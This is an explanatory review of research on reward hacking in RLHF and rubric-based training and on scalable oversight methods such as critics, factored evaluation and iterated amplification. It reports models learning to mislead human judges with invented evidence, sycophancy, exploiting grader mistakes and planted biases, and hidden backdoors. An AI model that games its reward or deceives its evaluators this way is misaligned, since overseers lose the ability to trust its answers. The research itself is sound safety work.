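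People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which answers came from the trained model. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 students who checked programs had ten minutes. They earned more money for correct verdicts. In all three versions, approval rose while correctness barely changed, and people made more mistakes when judging the trained model's answers.

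| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The readers' error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance, so further training on their verdicts would favour wrong answers. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, readers accepted 41.0% of the untrained model's answers and 65.1% of those from the model trained on ratings of arguments. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly faulty reasoning about causes. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Its faulty programs could pass every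 test the students wrote.

These results are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. This doesn't show that the other results are wrong, but the percentages in the table are no longer a sound estimate of what ordinary training on human feedback does. The selection argument doesn't depend on those percentages, though it leaves open how large the effect is in practice.

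Approval can also reward sycophancy, or telling askers what they want to hear. A model can often guess what that is from the wording of the question, and it doesn't need a good argument, as it would in ordinary persuasion. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues (2023) in which people approved of flawed but sycophantic answers, and a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. In another part of that work, a model misled people, but this is weaker evidence about ordinary training because the researchers had told the model to deceive them.

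### How a rubric becomes a reward

One response to the weakness of overall ratings is to score each answer on many separate criteria, listed in a rubric. Rubrics come from education, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI researchers adopted them because it is hard to tell from a single number why an answer is good or bad. A well-known example is HealthBench, a 2025 test made up of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, covering matters such as factual accuracy, safety and communication. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics written for individual questions as the reward in training.

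Only the scoring differs from other training by reward, and it has three steps:

1. Someone writes a rubric for each question and gives every criterion a weight, which is positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. For large training sets, language models usually write the rubrics.
2. A grader, usually another language model, reads each answer and decides for every criterion whether it applies.
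3. A formula turns these decisions into a score between 0 and 1.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of rubric scoring in which an answer earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and every negative criterion it avoids. The score is the total earned divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The table applies this to an invented rubric for the question of whether to have LASIK.

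| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions halos and glare at night | 5 | yes | yes |
| Explains that the surgery is permanent | 4 | no | yes |
| Asks whether the person drives at night | 3 | no | yes |
| Recommends an eye examination first | 2 | yes | yes |
| Promises that the person will never need glasses | −6 | no | no |

The weights add up to 20. Answer A earns 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 points and scores 0.65, while answer B earns all 20 and scores 1. The list of criteria is more informative than a single rating, and a doctor could read it and object to a weight. However, if answer B also stated that halos always disappear within a week, it would still score 1. The laser trial shows that this claim is false, but no criterion covers it.

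A high score can therefore be undeserved because the grader misapplied a criterion or because the rubric left something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these cases apart.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. In each field they compared a weak, cheap grader (GPT-4o-mini) with a stronger, costlier one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but they did not train on the panel's verdicts. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader's verdicts matched the panel's on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. The strong grader's verdicts matched on 92.1% in both fields.

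With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how much of the model's newly earned credit all three panel members rejected. That share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. As in the selection example, the model's new credit came increasingly from the grader's mistakes. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because they count only credit that all three panel members rejected.

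The 53,447 mistakes fell into a few types of similar size. In 36.0% of them, a criterion asked for several things and the grader accepted an answer with only some of them, such as one that mentioned halos but not how common they are. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or never stated. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better grader thus seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

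HealthBench provided an independent check on the medical runs because its rubrics were not used in this training. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

These experiments relied on weaknesses the graders already had. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the weaknesses themselves. They added 0.5 to a model judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, which could be certain words, a set format, blessings for the reader, or praise of the answer itself. They also kept the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

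Rewarding blessings or self-praise hurt the model's performance in the runs on health questions. Without a bonus, training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for blessings the score reached only 43.2, and with one for self-praise it fell to 36.1. Wang and colleagues also found that a model learns to exploit a planted preference sooner if the preferred feature already tends to appear in good answers. In an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words after about 116 steps and one for self-praise after about 478. A grader's preference for something that usually accompanies quality may look harmless in a test of the grader, but training is likely to exploit it sooner than other preferences.

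### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate grader cannot penalise a fault that no criterion covers. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader against answers from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

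On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The strong grader limited the fall in overall quality, which was about half as large as with the weak grader in medicine and smaller still in science. But even in science, where the strong grader did best, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

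The rubrics' emphasis on content may be the reason. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or forbid unwanted content. The rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench were somewhat more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance arises because an author can list the facts a good answer should contain but cannot foresee every way an answer might mislead. Like the expert who gets 0.2 for accuracy and 1 for polish, the model is rewarded more for adding content than for avoiding errors. During training it met more of the criteria that reward content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

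This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. The judges in both comparisons were models. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but doctors might not share its overall preference for the untrained model's shorter answers.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in search-engine terms. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. A search that returns every document has perfect recall but is useless. A standard rubric score works like recall, because it measures how much of the desired content an answer includes and mostly ignores the rest of the answer. In the paper's medical experiment, training on such a score raised recall from 22.6%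 to 35.7%. Precision, here the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. The answers became almost four times as long, and a judge without a rubric preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time.

### Stopping early and dropping criteria at random

If a score becomes misleading only after long training, a developer can stop sooner, but it is hard to know when. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a cheap grader and checked the results every 20 steps with a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much. In medicine, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72%, so a developer who watched only the training score would have seen no reason to stop. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points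 from its peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no expensive grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. Those answers become more likely as long as training is teaching the model to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In their runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. But it shares the rubric's omissions, so it can show that a grader has become unreliable but not that the rubric lacks an important criterion.

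Yang and colleagues' own remedy is to remove a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies a single criterion should raise the score only some of the time. They score all answers to a question against the same shortened rubric, which keeps comparisons between them fair, and use the full rubric for evaluation.

Suppose one answer beats its competitors by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second, so the answer that is better in several ways receives the steadier reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

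Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, did best when about half the criteria were dropped at each step. Over the last third of training, the stronger grader's average score was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science than without the method. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine made the result slightly worse than dropping none. Some rubrics state the same requirement several times, and if three copies each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block improved the results further.

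Random dropping slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropping. The peaks were close, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science, so a developer who could recognise the peak would get most of the benefit by stopping there. Each condition had only one training run. The stronger grader also used a rubric, so the experiment measured how far the model exploited the weaker grader's mistakes but could not detect faults that the rubric left out. Random dropping would not obviously help with those faults, because it can only remove criteria.

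### Making accuracy count

Another approach is to change how the parts of the score combine. In the opening example, the expert neglected accuracy because polish could make up for it. If the score were the product 0.2a × p, the expert would do best with an even split between accuracy and polish, and the low weight on accuracy would no longer matter.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this idea to questions about images. Its rubrics mark some criteria as essential, and an answer that fails any of these scores zero overall. Where a criterion has a definite right value, a language model only copies the value from the answer, without seeing the correct one, and a fixed program compares the two. Models trained this way scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained with checks on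 final answers only. The benchmarks have known answers, so the gains are weak evidence that the method would help with questions like the one about LASIK.

Ryu and colleagues address such questions more directly with a reward called FORK, which adds precision to the rubric score. A model first splits the answer into sentences. Each criterion then has one unit of credit, shared equally among the sentences that help to meet it, so three sentences that repeat the warning about halos get a third each. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. A grader separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct, and precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. With R for recall, the basic version of the reward is their harmonic mean:

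F = 2PR / (P + R).

An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 would score 0.5 under an ordinary average but only 0.18 here. An answer with 0.5 on both would score 0.5 either way.

The table gives the results on medical questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge without a rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length (untrained = 1) | Win rate |
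|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Preference for the whole answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria in the third row rewarded answers for being factually correct and for containing nothing unnecessary. They made almost no difference, presumably because an answer could fail both and still earn the points for everything else. Using an ordinary average of precision and recall also worked less well, because recall fell to 26.2% while precision rose a little further, to 55.3%. On HealthBench, FORK's win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for the standard score.

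Rewarding the model whenever a grader preferred its whole answer to the untrained model's raised the win rate nearly as much as FORK did, although the answers covered less. The win rates depend heavily on the instructions given to the judge. One variant of FORK, which used precision criteria written before training, won 20.7% of comparisons under the main instructions and 88.6% under another set. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but the gap between the standard score and FORK is too large to dismiss so easily.

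FORK still needs a grader that can recognise a false sentence. Ryu and colleagues chose one by comparing five candidates with the majority verdict of three leading models on 40 answers. The chosen grader's judgements of factual correctness had a correlation of 0.70 with that verdict, and the comparison involved no doctors. If the grader accepts the false claim that halos always disappear within a week, answer B loses no points for including it.

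## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

Most methods of scalable oversight, which let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system, also need a judge who can recognise a false answer. They rest on an argument with three premises:

1. For many tasks, a solution is easier to verify than to find.
2. Open-ended questions resemble those tasks closely enough for the same to be true of them.
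3. When a person cannot verify an answer alone, help from other experts can make it possible.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a few minutes by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Choosing a phone is closer to an open-ended question, since buyers weigh how it feels in the hand against how long the battery lasts, yet they can compare two phones without being able to build either. Help can also make checking easier. A reader who would never have found the mistake on page 40 of a long mathematical proof may understand it once another mathematician points to the line.

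The argument that checking an answer is easier than producing it looks weakest for design flaws that nobody thought to look for. For example, a file name in a test for scheming might reveal to the model that it is being tested. That flaw is easy to confirm, but only once someone has thought to look at the file name.

### What makes an answer easy to verify

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems, probably including large sudokus, cannot be solved quickly. But since NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, this belief is no evidence that the answers to a typical question are easy to verify.

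Some things are easier to make than to verify. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, but nobody knows a practical way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the maker also provides the two primes. Someone asking a question can similarly refuse any answer that comes without a justification they can follow. This works well as long as such justifications exist. If no argument for the safety of a powerful AI system is simple enough for people to follow, the asker will reject every answer, including the right one.

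Confirming a fault is also much easier than confirming that there is none. Two sevens in one row are enough to reject a sudoku solution. One working attack shows that a program is insecure, but to show that it is secure, a reviewer has to rule out every attack.

Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, which could be in any of 1,000 places, and a reviewer has time to examine 100 of them. If there is a flaw, the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it, so an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 47%. Now suppose a critic lists 20 suspicious places, and the list includes the flaw, if there is one, 80% of the time. The reviewer examines a fifth as many places, and finding nothing lowers the probability to 17%. This example supports the third premise, but someone has to measure the 80% on designs whose flaws they already know, and the critic may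 do worse on new kinds of flaws.

### The case that Leike and Christiano make

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) defended OpenAI's plan to have AI systems produce most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a football match without playing well themselves. Employers spend much less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If those judgements were worthless, companies that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest.

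Leike's most relevant example is academic research, where quality is notoriously hard to judge. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet when two committees judge the same paper, they agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. The committees did better than that, so a short review carries information, but two committees can also agree because they share a bias. Leike limits his claim to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which may not be the same as advancing knowledge.

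He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is yours. Shops sell many nutritional supplements that lack the benefits or even the ingredients on the label, because a buyer would need laboratory equipment to find out. The exception that matters most for AI is work whose author wants to deceive the evaluator. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and an evaluator who doesn't know this trick will miss it. If running suspicious code is too dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

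Paul Christiano took a similar position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had doubted that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment. Christiano replied that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He offered this as practical experience and gave little argument for it. He also warned that developers will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in use may not lead them to correct their mistakes in time.

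How strong the premise must be depends on the plan. In the discussion of his *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike separated two claims. The stronger is that people can reject every bad alignment proposal without help. If so, training on their ratings would be enough, but he thought the claim was probably false. His own hopes rested on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Even if that is true, evaluation could still be too hard for the people who have to do it.

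One participant in that discussion imagined 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals that look promising to a reviewer, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. Choosing a proposal because it looks promising would then almost never produce a correct one. Another participant replied that the same reasoning would imply that almost all persuasive work by human researchers is wrong, which it isn't. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because nobody draws proposals at random.

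 What counts is how often the model produces correct and convincingly wrong proposals before training, and how far training then favours the convincing ones.

Leike also argued that if nobody can evaluate alignment research, human researchers have a problem too, because anyone who finds a solution won't be able to convince others. A commenter replied that people who propose solutions make honest mistakes, but rarely select their proposals for looking safe while being unsafe. Another commenter feared that convincing others would be too easy, as in cryptography, where experts spent far more effort learning to recognise a good cipher than designing any particular one. They still cannot prove that AES, the most widely used cipher, is secure.

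### Wentworth's objection

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth argues that when people outsource alignment research, their own ignorance will limit the results more than any weakness of the AI system. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client doesn't understand why.

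In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the network and reports that the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer. But a prediction of likely text is not an assessment of the plan, so the lack of deception is no reason to trust it. Wentworth expects real cases to be subtler.

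Choosing between experts doesn't solve the problem, because a client who cannot judge the work usually cannot judge the worker either. Trial and error doesn't solve it either, because a client cannot correct a failure without noticing it. Better interfaces help with some mistakes. In a story Wentworth retells, pilots kept pulling the wrong one of two identical levers until designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But the designers had to know about the mistake first. Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

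Jonathan Paulson, a reader, objected that this argument proves too much, because companies outsource thinking all the time and Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself. Wentworth replied that outsourcing usually succeeds because the buyer could have done each part of the work, only needs to keep up appearances, or is buying something standardised, such as a simple will. He added that experts can to some extent tell when other experts are wrong, even if clients cannot. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work.

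Oversight is easier to design if experts recognise one another's errors, because the asker then doesn't need their expertise. The asker still needs a way to make them report the errors they see. Debate, in which two experts argue for opposing verdicts, is one organised way to do this. This approach fails if all the available experts have the same blind spot or gain by keeping quiet.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, pointed out that a buyer with no expertise can offer a prize whenever success is obvious. Prizes therefore suit closed tasks, including very hard ones. President Kennedy, for example, could have promised $500 million to whoever landed astronauts on the moon. But Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody yet had a standard method of testing whether a medicine worked.

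Two replies concern what follows if Wentworth is right. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, noted that people too ignorant to recognise a good solution would also fail to find one themselves. Wentworth answered that those who want to outsource the problem have usually not tried to understand it. Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, thought the post left out that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. She expected some benefit from outsourcing if developers move one step at a time and have strong protection against deception, which they don't yet know how to build.

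Wentworth later returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where a commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Part of the disagreement disappears when the question is whether a particular property is easy to verify. A person can easily verify that a chair holds their weight, but may not connect it with the sore neck they get months later. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that some types of alignment research are likewise easier to evaluate than others, and he is more hopeful about automating those.

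### Credence goods

Wentworth mentions an uncle who paid for an app to keep track of his customers. The uncle could not tell beforehand whether the developer was competent, but he noticed that the app was slow and full of bugs. Economists call such a product an experience good, because buyers learn its quality by using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, coined the term "credence goods" for services that buyers cannot judge even afterwards. For example, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same whether or not it was diseased.

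Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, brought the later theory into one model. An expert who both diagnoses a problem and sells the treatment can provide too much, provide too little, or charge for treatment never given. Which safeguards work depends on what the customer can observe and what the law can enforce.

Suppose a filling costs a dentist 50 to provide and a crown costs 200, and the crown would also fix a tooth that needs only a filling. At prices of 100 and 400, the dentist earns 50 on a filling and 200 on a crown, so they have a reason to recommend crowns to everyone. At prices of 100 and 250, the dentist earns 50 either way and no longer has that reason. Removing the incentive this way requires verifiable treatment, meaning that the patient can tell which one they received. Otherwise the dentist could put in a filling,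 charge for a crown and earn 200.

Under liability, the dentist must repair the tooth successfully, and a flat price of 250 for any repair is enough. The dentist then chooses the cheapest treatment that works, and the patient doesn't need to know which it was. But a filling brings a profit of 200 and a crown only 50, so the dentist must be unable to turn patients away after the diagnosis. Someone must also be able to establish whether the repair succeeded.

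When one expert diagnoses and another treats, the first has no incentive to sell treatment, provided they receive no commission. This separation makes sense when the extra examination costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Second opinions also require cheap examinations, as well as experts whose mistakes are independent.

Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. In 28% of visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often. If two dentists did this independently at that rate, both would recommend unnecessary treatment about 7.8% of the time. But a patient who accepts treatment only when both dentists recommend it will also miss more of the treatment they need. If each dentist independently overlooks a real problem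 10% of the time, at least one of them will overlook it 19% of the time.

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 participants play buyers and sellers in a laboratory. In theory, either liability or verifiable treatment should have produced efficient trade, but in the experiment liability made a large difference and verifiability only a small one. Competition lowered prices but did not make trade more efficient when sellers were not liable.

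With an AI expert, the score takes the place of the price. The equivalent of equal profits is a score that is the same whether the expert recommends LASIK or advises against it. This removes a reason to lie but gives the expert no reason to find out which answer is right, so it helps only if the expert does the research anyway. Liability works only if a later outcome reveals the truth, and advice on LASIK and assessments of AI risk often lack such an outcome. Second opinions from two copies of one model are easy to get but far from independent. Separating diagnosis from repair is easier to arrange, since a developer can train one model to find faults and another to repair them, without rewarding the first for how much repair work follows.

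Alexander Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested credence goods markets with language models as experts. Markets made up only of people were generally more efficient, because human experts often cared about their customers and customers trusted them more. The AI experts earned more, at the customers' expense. When human experts could delegate to a model and choose its objective, markets did better than the all-human ones, but only if customers could see that objective. People who put questions to a trained model can seldom inspect its actual objective, so this condition may be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory.

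### Models as critics

The most direct test of the third premise is to give a judge a critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's answer. William Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws with these critiques than without them, although the task was not hard for them. He suspected that they may not have been very careful. The researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could say what was wrong. The gap was small but did not shrink in larger models, so a critic may detect flaws that it doesn't report.

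In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique computer code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers, and the critic was rewarded for pointing them out. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone.

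Catching more bugs is useful only if it helps people judge more accurately whether a program works. In a talk published as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described a test in which people tried to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. Those with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and he called the result a "resounding 'maybe'".

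False reports of flaws can cancel out the benefit of finding real ones. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic finds 16 of these bugs but also reports a bug in 24 of the 80 sound programs. A reviewer who believes every report makes 28 mistakes, by rejecting 24 sound programs and missing 4 bugs. Approving all 100 programs would result in only 20 mistakes. If the reviewer can dismiss three quarters of the false reports while still accepting the correct ones, the total falls to 10. The critic's value therefore depends on whether the reviewer can verify a reported flaw.

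Scientific papers are a harder test because their faults are more varied. Guijin Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the 91. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, so its true precision is probably higher than 6.1%.

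Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had a system based on GPT-5 look for mistakes in published AI papers, then had experts examine 316 of its reports. The experts confirmed 263 (83.2%), so about one in six was a false alarm. The system looked for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and calculations, and did not judge matters such as whether a paper's conclusions were important. The 83.2% therefore applies to the parts of open-ended work that have definite answers, and it does not measure how many errors the system missed. Both experiments used 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. However, the models whose work needs checking are improving too, and on questions with known answers, models have more trouble detecting the errors of strong models than those of weak ones.

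Developers can also train the expert to write answers that are easier to check. In the same talk, Leike described an experiment with school mathematics problems in which researchers trained one model to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept and another to write wrong solutions that it would accept. The verifier learned to tell them apart. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, people's accuracy fell. However, the model trained to write solutions that were easier to check solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting a model work privately first and then write a clear solution, but his team had not tried it. The training also needed ground truth to decide which solutions were correct, so it cannot be applied directly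 to a question such as whether to have LASIK.

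## Splitting the evaluation into questions a person can judge

A critic helps only if the judge can confirm the flaws it reports, and some flaws are as hard to confirm as the original answer was to judge. In factored evaluation, which Ought proposed, the judge turns the doubtful point into a new question. Two experts answer it, and a new judge chooses between their answers. If the new judge cannot choose, they ask a smaller question, and so on until a person can settle the question by reading a page or two.

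### The LASIK question from top to bottom

Ought applies this to the choice between LASIK and glasses. The table shows one path through the tree of questions, and the answers in the last row are invented.

| Question | Two experts' answers | How the judge chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Should I have LASIK or keep wearing glasses? | No, because of the risk of complications; yes, because it saves money and time | Asks which factors matter, how the options compare on them, and what decision follows |
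| What factors should I consider? | Appearance and effectiveness; fraud and mutations | Asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts and the most recent clinical trial mention |
| What factors does the most recent clinical trial mention? | Halos and sharpness of vision; cancer | Reads the trial |

Judges settle the rewards from the bottom up. The last judge reads the trial report, sees that it mentions halos and sharpness of vision but not cancer, and chooses the first answer. The expert who gave that answer earns the reward for the question, and the answer goes up to the middle judge, who also receives the winning answer about the Reddit posts. If neither source mentions fraud or mutations, the middle judge chooses the list containing appearance and effectiveness, and the expert who proposed it earns the reward. The asker at the top receives this list and the winning answers to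 the other two subquestions, then chooses between yes and no, which determines which of the two original experts earns the reward. Every choice in the tree can also be a reward signal for training a model.

Each judge sees only one question, the two answers to it and the answers to any subquestions the judge asked, so the question has to include everything that matters for answering it. For example, if the asker drives a lorry at night and the question about factors leaves that out, the judge has no reason to prefer a list that puts halos near the top.

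The argument that honest answers score higher also starts at the bottom. If the judge there reads the trial correctly, the true answer scores higher, so an expert who cares only about the score will give it. The judge one level up can then rely on the subanswers. If true subanswers are enough to tell the better list from the worse one, the honest answer scores higher at that level too, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the top. So people must judge the bottom questions correctly, and every question above must have subquestions whose true answers lead the judge to the better answer. Most doubts about factored evaluation concern the second requirement.

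### From splitting the work to splitting its evaluation

Factored evaluation grew out of the idea that many people, each doing a small piece of thinking, could together answer a question too hard for any of them. Ought calls this factored cognition, and at first it had people split up the work itself. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* describes a hypothetical worker called H, who studied computer science, wants to help and leaves for good after 15 minutes. H can tell whether two sentences imply a third, or find one way in which the first step of a plan could go wrong. Ought asked whether enough such pieces could solve any problem, and thought it reasonable to expect that they couldn't. If they could, nobody would need to learn anything that takes years to learn. Ought kept the goal of solving any problem this way as a way to find methods that scale well in practice.

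*Solving math problems by relay* describes an early trial from September to November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled ten-page documents with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the full ten minutes to read what others had tried. Groups made the most progress when the notes contained a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The trial was largely inconclusive, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have explained the poor results.

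In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers (factored evaluation). Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would now say which of two proposed answers was better. Ought saw little point in reproducing an expert's ability piece by piece when the expert could already produce good answers, and it wanted to use models trained in the ordinary way. It also expected that evaluating an answer would in many cases be easier than producing one. Splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks. The obvious shortcut was to let an expert answer a whole branch and have an opponent pick out the branches where the expert's answer was wrong, which is already close to factored evaluation.

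Ought's last reason for switching to factored evaluation was about training. People can split up a task and complete it to give a model an example to imitate, but if the model can't imitate the example exactly, training also requires a score that ranks its imperfect attempts. A judge can provide that score by choosing between two answers. Factored evaluation also allows for experts who don't want to help, whereas the original scheme assumed that everyone did.

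### Iterated amplification

Completing a whole tree for every training question would be far too expensive. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way around this called iterated amplification, in which a model learns to take the place of the lower part of the tree. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. H can do this several times.
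2. H uses the subanswers to answer the original question.
3. X trains on the question and H's answer until it can give such answers directly.
4. H repeats the process with the improved X and can now answer harder questions.

X's answers are random at first, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. Once X has learned to answer these, H can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X learns next. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines subanswers, and does most of the splitting and combining. H's way of doing this, rather than an outside score, defines a good answer, and it can reflect H's values as well as facts.

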